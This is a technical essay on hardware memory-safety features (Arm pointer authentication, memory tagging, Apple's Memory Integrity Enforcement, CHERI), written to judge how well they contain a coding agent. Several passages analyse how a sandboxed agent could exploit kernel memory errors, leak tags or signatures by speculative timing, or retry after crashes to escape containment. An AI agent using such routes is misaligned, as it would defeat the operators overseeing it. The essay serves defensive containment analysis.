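Watson and colleagues, who designed CHERI, describe this history in their 2024 article as an expensive arms race in which attackers got past new defences within a couple of years. They particularly blame defences that depend on random secrets. This dependence explains why address randomisation failed, but not the limits of non-executable memory, which needs no secret and still works as designed.

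A better explanation is the point at which each defence acts. Non-executable memory, address randomisation and control-flow integrity all act at step 4 or later, after the attacker has made the program perform an invalid access. The attacker can still use that access in other ways, such as leaking a secret or changing a permission. Szekeres and colleagues state that enforcing memory safety, which blocks an exploit in its first two steps, stops all memory corruption exploits. This is close to true by definition, so the practical question is how completely a particular mechanism enforces memory safety.

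Jacobs and colleagues tested this idea more systematically. They drew a graph of the abilities an attacker can gain from a memory error and the actions that lead from one ability to the next. They then marked which actions each of 40 representative defences blocks, and used a program to work out which goals an attacker could still reach. The defences that prevent invalid accesses generally met their stated goals under their stated assumptions. Most of those that act later left some class of attack open, although a few, including one that encrypts all of a program's data in memory, blocked every attack in the model.

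The analysis was also repeated without non-executable memory and read-only code, because many graphics processors lack both. Every defence against control-flow hijacking became unreliable, since an attacker could overwrite the code. The defences that prevent invalid accesses were unaffected. The analysis covers only designs and known kinds of attack, so a faulty implementation or a new technique could still defeat these defences.

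Full memory safety has rarely been tested in the real world because it was too slow to deploy. SoftBound, a software system that checks the bounds of every pointer, slowed programs by 67% on average. In a 2013 survey, Szekeres and colleagues found that defences that slowed programs by more than about 10% rarely came into wide use. The defences that attackers had years to study were therefore mostly fast ones that acted late in an attack. The survey's authors set aside new processor features as unrealistic, but hardware support is one way to make earlier checks fast enough to deploy.

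Android provides some evidence from software. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines of its C and C++ code, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure rests on a single bug in about five million lines, and people have had less time to search the newer code, but the gap is very large. Google caught the Rust bug, a buffer overflow, before release. Android's memory allocator had also made it unexploitable by surrounding large blocks of memory with pages that crash a program when it touches them.

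Partial enforcement is much less reliable. One version of SoftBound saved time by checking only writes, on the theory that an attacker who cannot make an invalid write cannot corrupt anything. But a program that reads from the wrong place can load a wrong value and act on it, and researchers found four ways past the defence. Leaving part of a program unchecked can also weaken a defence. Jacobs and colleagues identified 55 minimal combinations of defences that each blocked every attack in their model when protecting C or C++ code alone. When that code shared a program with Rust, only four of the 55 still did. Those four stop pointers from becoming invalid. Many of the others check a pointer only when it is used, which fails if an invalid pointer passes into code that lacks the check.

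## What does pointer authentication guarantee?

Pointer authentication lets a program detect, before it uses a stored pointer, that the pointer has changed. It does not prevent the change, so it acts late in an attack, after the invalid memory access. Arm introduced it in 2017 in version 8.3 of its processor architecture. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* dates the first deployment to 2018, in the company's A12 phone chip.

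### Signing and checking

A pointer on a 64-bit Arm processor takes up 64 bits, but the address often needs only about 48 of them. Pointer authentication stores a short code in the spare upper bits. It works in four steps:

1. The program runs a signing instruction on a pointer. The processor computes the code from the pointer, a secret key and a context value, and writes it into the upper bits.
2. The program stores the signed pointer in ordinary memory, where a memory error could overwrite it.
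3. Before using the pointer, the program runs a checking instruction with the same context value. The processor computes the code again and compares it with the stored one.
4. If the codes match, the processor removes the code and the pointer works normally. If they differ, the processor makes the pointer invalid, and the program crashes when it tries to use it.

In version 8.6 of the architecture, as *PACSan* (2022) notes, the failed check itself raises an exception.

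*ARM Pointer Authentication based Forward-Edge and Backward-Edge Control Flow Integrity for Kernels* (2019) gives the calculation as:

PAC = QARMA(key, pointer, context)

The processor shortens the output of QARMA, a cipher, to fit the pointer's spare bits. *PAC it up* (2018) describes the result as a message authentication code, a value that is hard to compute without the key.

The context is a 64-bit number that the program supplies to tie a pointer to one use. It need not be secret. For example, when a function starts, the program can sign the return address using the current stack pointer, which is the address of the function's working area in memory, as the context. If an attacker moves that signed return address to a function with a different working area, the check fails.

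The keys sit in processor registers that ordinary programs cannot read. *CryptSan* (2022) explains that privileged software, such as the kernel, gives each process its own key and switches keys when the processor moves from one process to another. The hardware holds up to five keys: two for code pointers, two for data pointers and one for general use. Apple's *Operating system integrity* says each key is 128 bits, but it describes only the two "B" keys, one for code pointers and one for data pointers, as separate for each process. A program can sign pointers with a key it cannot read, so an agent can sign pointers in its own programs, but it should have no way to sign one for the kernel.

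### The length of the code

A blind guess at an *n*-bit code has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of being right. The key is long, so the weak point is the number of spare bits in the pointer. One bit has to show which half of the address space the pointer belongs to, and memory tagging, a separate Arm feature, can take another eight. The rest is available for the code:

| Address bits | Memory tags in the pointer | Code length | Chance of one blind guess |
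|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 31 bits | 1 in 2,147,483,648 |
| 48 | No | 15 bits | 1 in 32,768 |
| 52 | No | 11 bits | 1 in 2,048 |
| 48 | Yes | 7 bits | 1 in 128 |
| 52 | Yes | 3 bits | 1 in 8 |

*PACMAN* (Ravichandran, Na and colleagues, 2022) reports that Apple's M1 chip uses 16-bit authentication codes, so a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. It also reports that the chip's addresses take 48 bits. That would leave only 15 bits of a 64-bit pointer for the code, unless the 48 already include the bit that selects which half of the address space the pointer refers to.

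Memory tags and authentication codes are both stored in a pointer's unused bits, so adding tags shortens the code. For a pointer with a 15-bit code, this makes a blind guess 256 times more likely to succeed. A system can shorten the codes on data pointers only and keep full-length codes on code pointers.

A wrong guess crashes the program, and Ravichandran and colleagues point out that a restarted program gets new keys, so the attacker learns nothing from earlier failures. An attacker would need about 45,000 attempts for an even chance of guessing a 16-bit code once, but only 89 for a 7-bit code. Against a kernel, each failure could crash the whole machine, which an operator would probably notice.

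Arm could have made guessing much harder by using more of the pointer. According to *LIPPEN* (2026), Arm kept the address readable so that the processor can start using the pointer before the check finishes and programmers can make sense of addresses when they debug a crash. *LIPPEN* proposes encrypting the whole pointer instead, but acknowledges that choosing a cipher, evaluating its security and supporting debugging remain difficult.

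### What systems sign

The hardware protects only the pointers that software signs. In its system software and built-in apps, Apple signs return addresses, function pointers, the tables that object-oriented programs use to find their methods, and some saved processor state. Other developers can turn the feature on in their own apps. Apple's talk *Adopt Memory Integrity Enforcement and Pointer Authentication* recommends it even for apps written in Swift, a memory-safe language, because Swift code usually shares a process with C libraries and so faces the same risk as Rust code mixed with C.

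Linux protects much less. Smith (2026) writes in *Experimenting with the AArch64 Pointer Authentication (Pauth) ABI on bare-metal* that the feature currently protects only return addresses on platforms that use the ELF program format, which include Linux. A specification for signing all code pointers has existed for about five years, but no public platform has adopted it. Smith describes a deadlock in which projects cannot use the scheme until compilers and libraries support it, and the suppliers of those tools will not add support until real projects want it. Some Linux distributions turn on return-address signing by default. The instructions for return-address signing are compatible with all 64-bit Arm machines but do nothing on processors without the feature, so the same program can be protected on one server and unprotected on another.

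### What a valid signature leaves open

Most data in a program has no signature. The nine-letter name changed a flag but no pointers, so pointer authentication would not detect it or most other data-only attacks.

Pointer authentication also does not check bounds. *Pointing in the Right Direction* (2018) observes that the authentication code protects the pointer but not the memory access made through it. A program that steps through an array checks the pointer and then does arithmetic on the bare address, which the authentication code does not protect. If the program steps past the end of the array, the access still goes ahead. The authentication code also does not record whether an object still exists. After a program frees an object, an old signed pointer to it still passes the check because its address, key and context are the same. *CryptSan* and *PACSan* use the signing instructions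 to build memory-safety checks, but such schemes depend on extra code in every protected program.

Pointer authentication does not fully prevent attackers from reusing signed pointers. A valid code means that the program signed this address with this key and context at some point, but the address may not be the right one now. If an attacker copies one signed pointer over another with the same key and context, the check passes without the attacker having to guess a code.

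Whether an attacker can substitute one signed pointer for another depends on the context used to sign them. For the pointer from a C++ object to its table of methods, Apple combines the pointer's location in memory with a value derived from the class name, so a copy stored elsewhere fails authentication. For ordinary function pointers, the default context is always 0, so one signed pointer can replace another signed with the same key. C programs copy function pointers freely, and an authentication code tied to one location would make the copies fail. Smith says the default scheme has to accommodate everything the C standard permits, and recommends that programmers set the context for such pointers by hand.

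Stricter contexts cause compatibility problems. Apple's engineers warn that a program that copies C++ objects byte by byte may crash, because the processor cannot distinguish this copying from an attacker's.

Apple also says in its talk that signing return addresses prevents an attacker from reusing one from an earlier call. Under the checking rule, this is true only if the context has changed. If the context is only the stack address, two calls that use the same stack address and key would produce interchangeable codes. Arm's *Feature names in A-profile architecture* (2024) lists a 2023 extension that adds the program counter, the address of the instruction being executed, to the context. This reduces the opportunities for reuse but does not eliminate them.

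### PACMAN

Ravichandran and colleagues showed that an attacker can guess wrong on the M1 without causing a crash, contrary to what the forgery odds assume. Their attack, PACMAN, makes the processor check a guessed code during speculative execution. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the failure along with the rest of the speculative work, so nothing crashes. But right and wrong guesses leave different traces inside the processor, which the attacker can tell apart by timing.

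The attacker in their experiments was an ordinary program without special privileges, and the target was the kernel. The program distinguished right codes from wrong ones in more than 99% of 20,000 trials. Each guess took 2.69 milliseconds, so trying all 65,536 codes would take about three minutes. In 50 full searches, run while the researchers browsed websites and made video calls on the machine, the attack found the right code 45 times. The other five searches returned no code rather than a wrong one, so an attacker could repeat a failed search. The researchers used codes found this way to make the kernel run a function of their choice.

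PACMAN finds the authentication code for one pointer at a time, without breaking the cipher or revealing the key. It needs an existing memory error in the target and a suitable piece of code to use, and the researchers added both to the kernel themselves. Suitable code appears to be common, since an automated search of the macOS kernel found 55,159 candidates, although the researchers did not show that each one works. They also did not test an attack from a virtual machine against its hypervisor. MIT CSAIL's *PACMAN Attacking ARM Pointer Authentication with Speculative Execution* (2022), the project's website, reports no known use by real attackers but adds that an attack would leave no logs.

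The attacker must also be able to run code on the machine and measure time precisely, which is hard for many remote attackers. A coding agent can already run code, so the only open question is whether its sandbox gives it a precise enough clock. The M1 did not offer ordinary programs a precise timer, so the researchers built one in software.

### The replies from Apple and Arm

Apple told The Record in 2022 that PACMAN posed no immediate risk to users and could not bypass the operating system's protections on its own. This is accurate, since the attack needs a separate bug, but pointer authentication is meant to protect systems that have bugs, so bypassing it is still a serious result. Apple was more direct in its later post on memory tagging, where it wrote that speculative checks had "exposed timing differences in our original implementation", which would let an attacker isolate the valid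 signature. The word "original" suggests that Apple has since changed the design, but Apple's post does not specify which chips have the change. *Demystifying Pointer Authentication on Apple M1*, by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, reports that Apple adapted Arm's design without publishing the details, so outsiders have had to work out much of it by experiment.

Arm first said that it would publish an update after investigating, Digital Trends reported. By September 2022, MIT CSAIL's page listed nine affected Arm core designs, including Neoverse V1 and N2, which are for servers and similar equipment. Marvell's *Security Advisory* (2022) confirmed that the company's chips with N2 cores were susceptible. Marvell overstates the attack by describing it as discovering the keys, but reasonably concludes that the feature still gives attackers an extra layer to get through. Arm's *security centre* now has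 a notice on PACMAN with an alternative sequence of instructions for checking pointers. Oddly, the notice is in a category that Arm defines as covering vulnerabilities that do not affect its products.

Ravichandran and colleagues discuss several remedies. Software could make the processor wait after every check, but programs that use the feature run these checks constantly, so this could slow them considerably. Designers could instead adapt existing defences against Spectre. Some of these hide the traces of speculative memory accesses, although other researchers have shown that information can still leak indirectly through timing. Others track data loaded from memory and would have to track the results of pointer checks too. Raising an exception as soon as a check fails, as version 8.6 does, is not enough by itself, because the processor discards exceptions on a wrongly predicted path.

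Arm has since defined a feature, FEAT_Spec_FPACC, aimed at the leak itself. In *target/arm*, a change to the QEMU emulator, Maydell says it guarantees that passing and failing checks have no materially different effect on caches and similar structures during speculation. A processor that implements the feature correctly should close the channel that PACMAN used. An operator would have to find out whether a particular server's processor has it.

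### What a containment argument can infer

Containing an agent requires preventing it from using a memory error to change the code or data of whatever enforces its sandbox. Pointer authentication cannot guarantee this, because its designers assume that the attacker can already do it. A comment in Apple's kernel source code, quoted by Ravichandran and colleagues, describes the threat model as an attacker who can read and write arbitrary memory in the target, possibly including the kernel. An agent with that access could edit the record of which files it may open without changing any signed pointer.

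Pointer authentication supports the narrower claim that an agent with such a bug is unlikely to redirect the kernel's execution by forging a signed pointer. This holds only if the kernel signs the pointer the agent targets, the agent has no matching signed pointer to copy, and the processor doesn't leak the results of speculative checks. Under those conditions, each attempt has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of success, and most failures are visible. Apple's crash logs, for instance, note when an authentication failure may have caused a crash, so an operator can suspend the agent after the first such crash.

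## What does memory tagging guarantee?

Memory tagging acts earlier in an attack than pointer authentication. The processor checks each memory access as it happens, so it can stop an overflow or a use-after-free at the first invalid read or write, before the attacker has corrupted anything. It stops some of these errors every time, stops others with a known probability, and misses the rest. Arm published its version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. *TIKTAG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Pixel 8 phone was the first device to adopt MTE, in October 2023.

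### How the check works

MTE divides memory into blocks of 16 bytes and gives each block a four-bit tag, from 0 to 15. The processor stores these tags separately from the program's data. Each pointer also carries a tag in its unused upper bits. When a program reads or writes through a pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the tag of the block at that address and raises a fault if they differ.

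Software chooses the tags. The memory allocator, which hands out memory as a program runs, normally picks a tag for each new allocation, applies it to every block in the allocation and returns a pointer with the same tag. Copying the pointer also copies the tag. Kim and colleagues list allocators in Android, Chrome and the Linux kernel that choose tags at random so that an attacker has to guess them.

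The processor can report a mismatch in three ways. In synchronous mode, it raises a fault at the instruction that caused the mismatch, and the access does not take effect. In asynchronous mode, the access goes ahead and the processor reports the fault later, when it switches to another task. Asymmetric mode is synchronous for reads and asynchronous for writes.

Only synchronous mode reliably prevents the damage. If an agent triggers an invalid write to the host kernel's permission records, an asynchronous check reports the write after the record has changed, and the agent may already have used its new permission. Asymmetric mode has the same weakness because it also delays the report for writes. The delayed modes exist because they are faster, but server operators may not have to choose between modes. Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial Ampere server that supports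 only synchronous mode and measured a slowdown of about 10% (*Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*).

### Three neighbouring allocations

Suppose an allocator has handed out three 16-byte pieces of memory in a row:

| Allocation | Addresses | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1024 to 1039 | 3 |
| B | 1040 to 1055 | 9 |
| C | 1056 to 1071 | 5 |

The program's pointer to B has tag 9. If the program copies 17 bytes into B, one at a time, the first 16 writes succeed because the tags match. The seventeenth write goes to address 1056, where the tag is 5, so the processor blocks it and C is unchanged.

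Now suppose the program frees B but keeps its pointer to B. The allocator gives the same 16 bytes to another part of the program and changes their tag from 9 to 12. If the program uses the old pointer, which still has tag 9, the processor blocks the access.

Protection against sequential overflows is deterministic as long as the allocator always gives neighbouring allocations different tags. Such an overflow moves through memory byte by byte, so it has to enter the next allocation, where the tag is different. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025), which describes MTE on a server chip, also distinguishes sequential overflows, which correct tagging always catches, from use-after-free errors, which it catches only with some probability.

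If the allocator picks the new tag for B at random, it will pick 9 again one time in 16, and the old pointer will work. *Beyond Tag Collision* (2025) gives the chance of detecting an error with *t*-bit tags as:

(2^*t* − 1) / 2^*t*

With four-bit tags, the chance of detection is 15/16, or 93.75%. The same chance applies to an overflow that reaches a distant object with a random tag, and to one that reaches a neighbouring object if the allocator does not ensure that neighbours have different tags.

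An allocator could avoid giving a block the same tag twice in a row. The processor would then always catch a stale pointer after the block's first reuse, but the second reuse would have a 1 in 15 chance of restoring the old tag. With only 16 tags, an allocator must eventually repeat one for the same block. Longer tags would help, but they use more memory. A four-bit tag for every 16 bytes adds about 3%, and an eight-bit tag would add about 6%.

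An attacker who gets a fresh random tag on each attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once within eleven attempts. *Sticky Tags* (Gorter, Kroes and colleagues) points out that many targets survive failed attempts, including servers that restart, web browsers, and Linux kernels, which by default can often keep running after an internal error. A coding agent whose sandbox restarts automatically after a crash could likewise keep trying.

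An exploit is less likely to succeed if it needs several invalid accesses to objects with independent tags. Two such accesses both succeed by luck one time in 256, and three all succeed one time in 4,096. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) concludes that MTE does not provide sound memory safety but very probably makes most memory exploits unreliable and detectable, though this holds only while the attacker has to guess the tags.

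### Errors that tags do not catch

In the earlier example, the server record's eight-byte name and its permission flag fit in one 16-byte block, so they have the same tag. MTE therefore does not detect when the ninth letter of a name overwrites the flag. A larger record would have the same problem, because the allocator gives every block of an allocation the same tag. Programmers could store the flag in a separate allocation, but they would have to know in advance which fields needed protection.

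MTE also misses small overflows into padding. If a program asks for ten bytes, the allocator has to reserve a 16-byte block, and a write to the eleventh byte passes the check. Such an overflow is usually harmless, since no other object uses the padding.

Some defects can occur without a tag mismatch. A program that reads memory before initializing it may reveal old contents, but the tags match because the read stays within a live allocation. In a type confusion, a program treats an object of one type as another, for example by interpreting a number as an address. The first access can use the correct tag, although a later access through the misread value may still fail a check.

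The protection also depends on which memory software tags. Many systems tag only memory that programs request while running. Apple notes that under the original specification, the processor does not check accesses to untagged memory such as global variables, which often hold a program's configuration.

### Leaked tags on existing phones

In 2024, two research groups showed that attackers could discover tags without making guesses that might crash the program. Both used speculative execution, as PACMAN did against pointer authentication. A tag mismatch in work the processor later discards does not cause a crash, but it can leave a measurable trace.

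Gorter and colleagues reported the first evidence from real devices, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 8 Pro, that matching and mismatching tags have measurably different effects on the cache. Google researchers had earlier looked for such a leak and found none. The threat model in Gorter and colleagues' paper includes attacks by a program on its kernel and by a virtual machine on its host, but the experiments were on phones and did not test an attack on a hypervisor.

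Kim and colleagues used leaked tags to defeat MTE-based protections in Chrome and the Linux kernel on Pixel 8 phones. Their TikTag attacks found a tag in less than four seconds with a success rate above 95%. An attacker still needs a separate memory error to exploit, but can wait to trigger it until they know the tags match, which makes the 15/16 chance of detection almost irrelevant.

Arm publicly acknowledged the problem in December 2023. Android's security team classed it as a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8 and decided to address it in Android's own defences. Chrome's team chose not to fix it in V8, the browser's JavaScript engine, because V8's sandbox is not meant to keep memory contents or tags secret. Kim and colleagues partly agreed with that decision, since Chrome did not turn on its MTE protection by default.

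Gorter and colleagues proposed StickyTags, a design that prevents overflows into nearby objects even if the attacker knows every tag. It sorts objects by size into separate regions and assigns the 16 tags in a fixed, repeating order, so each object's tag differs from those of the 15 slots on either side. This gives 240 bytes of protection in each direction for the smallest objects and 3.75 megabytes for the largest. StickyTags fully stopped seven of the eight real spatial vulnerabilities in its evaluation.

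The fixed pattern has two weaknesses. An attacker who can jump exactly 16 slots will find a matching tag. A slot also keeps its tag when a new object reuses it, so an old pointer to that slot still works. Gorter and colleagues leave use-after-free errors to other defences.

| Error | Secret random tags, with neighbours always different | Fixed tags, as in StickyTags |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow into the next object | Always blocked | Always blocked |
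| Jump to a more distant object | Missed about 1 time in 16 | Always blocked within 15 slots, but not beyond |
| Use of an old pointer after a new object takes the slot | Missed about 1 time in 16 | Not blocked |
| Overflow inside one allocation | Not blocked | Not blocked |

If the random tags leak, an attacker can avoid every failure marked "1 time in 16" by waiting for a match. The first row does not change, because neighbouring tags differ whether or not the attacker knows them.

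### Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple concluded that the original MTE was too weak to defend against real attackers. It worked with Arm on a stronger specification, Enhanced MTE, which appeared in 2022. In September 2025 it announced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which combines the enhanced tags with changes to its processors and operating systems. All of MIE's checks are synchronous. MIE is in the iPhone 17 range and in Macs with the M5 chip. It is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes, and other developers can turn it on for their own apps.

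The first part of MIE is a set of memory allocators that group objects by type and keep each group in a separate area of memory. This makes a typical use-after-free attack difficult, because the attacker has to free an object and get the program to put a different type of object in the same place, so that the program misinterprets one as the other. The allocators can separate areas only by whole pages, which are 16 kilobytes on an iPhone, so they cannot protect small objects of similar types from each other. Apple uses tags only for those cases, so the processor has fewer checks to make.

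Enhanced MTE also partly protects untagged memory. Code that accesses untagged memory from a tagged region must now have that region's tag, which makes it harder for an attacker to use an overflow in a tagged object to change a global variable.

Apple calls the third part Tag Confidentiality Enforcement. A small monitor, which has more privilege than the kernel, protects the stored tags and the kernel allocator's records even if an attacker has taken over the kernel. When the kernel accesses memory on an app's behalf, its accesses must pass the same tag checks as the app's, so the app cannot use a system call to get around them.

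Apple also addressed three ways an attacker might learn or predict tags. It designed its processors so that tag values do not influence speculative execution, which is meant to rule out attacks like TikTag. It frequently resets the generator that produces random tags, so that past tags do not reveal future ones. The third problem was Spectre variant 1, which exploits a wrongly predicted test in existing code. The general remedies slow a processor too much for consumer devices, so Apple limited what such a leak can reach, which makes it much less useful but does not eliminate it. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code for an exploit to work more than 95% of the time, although one might be enough if it is related to the bug under attack.

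### Apple's test against real exploits

Apple's own attack team tested MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple devices so that they would work on a system with MIE. It also tried newer vulnerabilities it thought most likely to survive. Apple published results for six real chains and showed that the allocators, the tags or both stopped each one at several steps. The team could not restore any of the six, even by substituting new bugs.

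This test was demanding in that the attackers knew the design thoroughly, had years to study it and could choose favourable bugs. But Apple was evaluating its own product and did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. A skilled team's failure to rebuild a chain is also weaker evidence than a proof that it cannot be done.

Apple acknowledges that some bugs survive, such as overflows inside a single allocation. It says such bugs are extremely rare and that even fewer would support a complete exploit. It also says the few remaining effects of memory corruption were too unreliable for attackers to build on. That finding covers only the bugs Apple tried, and another pair could behave differently.

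### The Calif exploit

On 14 May 2026, Calif, a small security company, announced the first public kernel exploit on a Mac with MIE switched on. It worked on an M5 machine running macOS 26.4.1. The exploit started from an ordinary user account, made only normal system calls, and gained root access (full administrator control). It combined two vulnerabilities in a data-only attack.

Bruce Dang, one of the researchers, found the bugs on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview helped identify the bugs and assisted throughout. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past MIE was harder for the model to do alone and required the team's expertise.

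In July, *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) identified the two flaws as a type confusion and a leak of uninitialised kernel memory, both in code that connects to network file servers. Neither is a simple overflow from one allocation into the next, the case that tags are certain to catch. The leak involved reading a buffer that the kernel owned but had not filled, which tags do not prevent.

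Apple fixed both flaws in macOS 26.6, released on 27 July. In *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026), Apple credits the type confusion to Calif "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" and to four other researchers or teams. The number of credits suggests that the bug was fairly easy to find and that most of the difficulty lay in exploiting it under MIE. Apple lists the impact of the type confusion as a system crash and that of the leak as disclosure of kernel memory. Neither description mentions that the two flaws together had led to full control of the machine. Both entries describe repairs to the faulty code, not changes to MIE.

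In an earlier update, Apple also credited Calif and Claude with finding a kernel flaw that is not one of the two in the exploit. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* describes it as an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its storage.

### Did MIE fail?

9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* described the result as a five-year Apple effort bypassed in five days. This comparison is misleading because Apple spent the five years designing and building a defence for many devices, while Calif spent the five days on one exploit, after its researchers had already studied how to attack systems with memory tags. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) called getting past MIE a real achievement but described The Wall Street Journal's coverage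 as hyperbolic.

Calif wrote that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof". When Apple announced MIE, it said that perfect security does not exist and that it aimed to make exploits much more expensive. One successful exploit is therefore consistent with what Apple promised, but it shows that MIE does not make a kernel safe from memory errors.

The exploit is also evidence about cost, the standard Apple set for itself. Apple designed MIE mainly against spyware companies, whose exploit chains cost millions of dollars. Calif, a small team using an AI model, needed about a week. However, Calif started with the ability to run programs on a Mac, whereas spyware usually has to break into a phone from outside and pass through several layers. Calif's exploit is therefore closer to one stage of a spyware attack than to a whole one.

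One working exploit is also weak evidence of how many bugs MIE makes useless. Calif reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and July, and the exploit used two. Blazakis and colleagues call the pair especially powerful but not uniquely so. If most other bugs are useless under MIE, it has greatly reduced the number of ways to attack a device, but the reduction is much smaller if many other pairs would work just as well. The public evidence does not show which is closer to the truth.

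Calif's starting point is more relevant to containment than a spyware company's, because a coding agent that runs directly on a Mac can also execute programs and make system calls from an ordinary account. A sandbox might block the calls that the exploit needed, and Calif did not demonstrate an escape from a sandbox or a virtual machine. Even so, an operator cannot assume that MIE makes it impossible for an agent to corrupt the kernel. An operator can reasonably assume that many memory errors will be difficult to exploit, but that some will not be.

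As with pointer authentication, a wrong guess at a tag normally causes a crash that an operator can act on. But an agent may never cause a crash if its overflow stays inside one allocation or if it learns the right tag first.

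## What does capability hardware such as CHERI guarantee?

CHERI replaces the ordinary 64-bit pointer with a capability, a longer, hardware-protected pointer that carries its own bounds and permissions. Pointer authentication and memory tagging instead keep the 64-bit pointer and put a few check bits in its unused upper bits. A CHERI processor checks every read, write and instruction fetch against the capability that authorises it. The check does not depend on a secret, so an attacker has nothing to guess or leak.

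### The fields of a capability

On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits of ordinary memory, plus one bit that the hardware keeps separately. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*, give the layout for Morello, an experimental processor that Arm built by adding CHERI to one of its server designs:

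| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 bits | Where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | 31 bits | The lowest and highest addresses it may access, in compressed form |
| Permissions | 18 bits | Whether it may read data, write data, run code, load or store other capabilities, and so on |
| Object type | 15 bits | Whether the capability is sealed (locked against use), and with which type |
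| Validity tag | 1 bit, stored separately | Whether this is a genuine capability |

Two full 64-bit bounds would not fit in 31 bits, so CHERI compresses them. This works because a pointer usually lies inside its object or close to it, so the upper bits of the address and the bounds are mostly the same, and the processor can reconstruct the bounds from the address. Small objects get bounds that are exact to the byte. For large objects only certain bounds are possible, so the memory allocator has to align those objects and add padding. An allocator that skipped the padding could hand out a capability that covers part of a neighbouring object.

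C programs sometimes compute a pointer slightly outside an object and bring it back before using it. The capability format allows this within limits, and the processor raises an exception only if the program tries to access memory through the pointer while it is out of bounds.

### Why a program cannot forge one

Morello's memory has one validity tag for each aligned block of 16 bytes, and no program can write to the tag directly. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a capability, the hardware clears the tag. The program can still read the bytes, but the processor will not accept them as a pointer.

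Watson and colleagues state two rules for individual instructions in their 2019 introduction. The first, provenance validity, is that a valid capability can come only from another valid capability, through an instruction designed for the purpose. The second, monotonicity, is that the new capability cannot have wider bounds or more permissions than the one it came from. (Sealing and exceptions allow controlled departures from the second rule.) *SCHERI* (2026) expresses monotonicity as an ordering, which, without a label the paper adds for its own analysis, is:

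(*p*, *b*, *e*) ⊑ (*p*′, *b*′, *e*′) when *p* ⊑ *p*′ and [*b*, *e*) ⊆ [*b*′, *e*′)

Here *p* stands for the permissions, *b* for the first address and *e* for the address just past the end. The derived capability is on the left and its parent on the right.

All capabilities therefore descend from a few that the processor creates at startup, when it clears every tag in memory and gives the firmware capabilities for the whole address space. Capabilities then pass from the firmware to the boot loader, the hypervisor, the operating system and finally each application. Each layer can pass on less access than it received, but never more.

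The rules also protect pointers the programmer never sees, such as return addresses. Overwriting a return address with data clears its tag, and the program crashes when the function returns, whereas with pointer authentication the attacker has some chance of guessing the correct authentication code. An attacker who could make the program copy one whole capability over another would keep the tag, so substitution is still possible, as it is with signed pointers. But the attacker could only substitute an existing capability, with its original bounds and permissions.

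### An overflow, from array access to trap

Suppose a program requests eight bytes for a user's name, and then copies in a nine-letter name without checking the length.

1. The allocator holds a capability for a large area of memory. From it, the allocator derives a narrower capability for addresses 2000 to 2007 and gives that to the program.
2. For each letter, the program moves the capability's address forward by one. The bounds do not change.
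3. Before each write, the processor checks that the tag is set, that the capability is not sealed, that it permits writing and that the address is within bounds. The first eight writes pass.
4. The ninth write is to address 2008. The bounds check fails, and the processor raises an exception before anything in memory changes. The operating system normally ends the program.

CHERI stops the write on every attempt, regardless of what lies at address 2008 or how far out of bounds the write goes. Memory tagging misses a distant out-of-bounds write about one time in 16. CHERI also stops small overflows into padding, which tagging doesn't detect.

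However, the check is only as precise as the capability's bounds. If the name shares a record with a permission flag and the program copies the name through a capability for the whole record, the ninth letter still switches on the flag, unless the programmer sets narrower bounds for the name.

Capabilities also help at the boundary between a program and the kernel. When a program asks the kernel to read a file, it specifies where in memory to put the contents. On an ordinary machine, the program passes a plain address, and if the kernel fails to check it properly, the program can cause the kernel to write to memory that the program itself could not. This is called the confused deputy problem. A CHERI program can pass a capability instead, and if the kernel writes only through that capability, it cannot write outside the memory the program was allowed to write. The protection depends on the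 kernel using the program's capability, because the kernel usually holds others that cover much more memory.

### Why freed memory is harder

An object's bounds are fixed when the program creates it, so every copy of its capability can carry them. But the program can free the object at any time, and doing so does not change the copies of its capability, which may remain in registers, on the stack and throughout the heap.

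Older capability machines revoked access through a central table. Each use of a capability went through the table, so deleting one entry disabled every copy. CHERI's designers avoided such tables because a lookup on every access is slow. According to Watson and colleagues (2024), omitting the table lets the processor check a capability while it is still calculating the address, but makes temporal safety more difficult. To revoke access to an object, the system has to find every copy of its capability.

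CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system adapted for CHERI, does this with a system called Cornucopia:

1. When a program frees an object, the allocator puts the memory in quarantine instead of reusing it, and marks it in a bitmap that has one bit for every 16 bytes.
2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, typically a quarter of the heap, the kernel starts a sweep.
3. The sweep searches for capabilities that point into marked memory and clears their tags. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists the places it covers: registers, stack, heap, global data and kernel memory.
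4. The allocator can then reuse the memory, since no working pointer to the old object remains.

The original Cornucopia had to stop the whole program at the end of each sweep to check registers and recently changed pages. Its successor, Cornucopia Reloaded (2024), removes most of that pause. If the program tries to load a capability from a page the sweep has not reached, the processor traps and the kernel cleans the page before the load continues.

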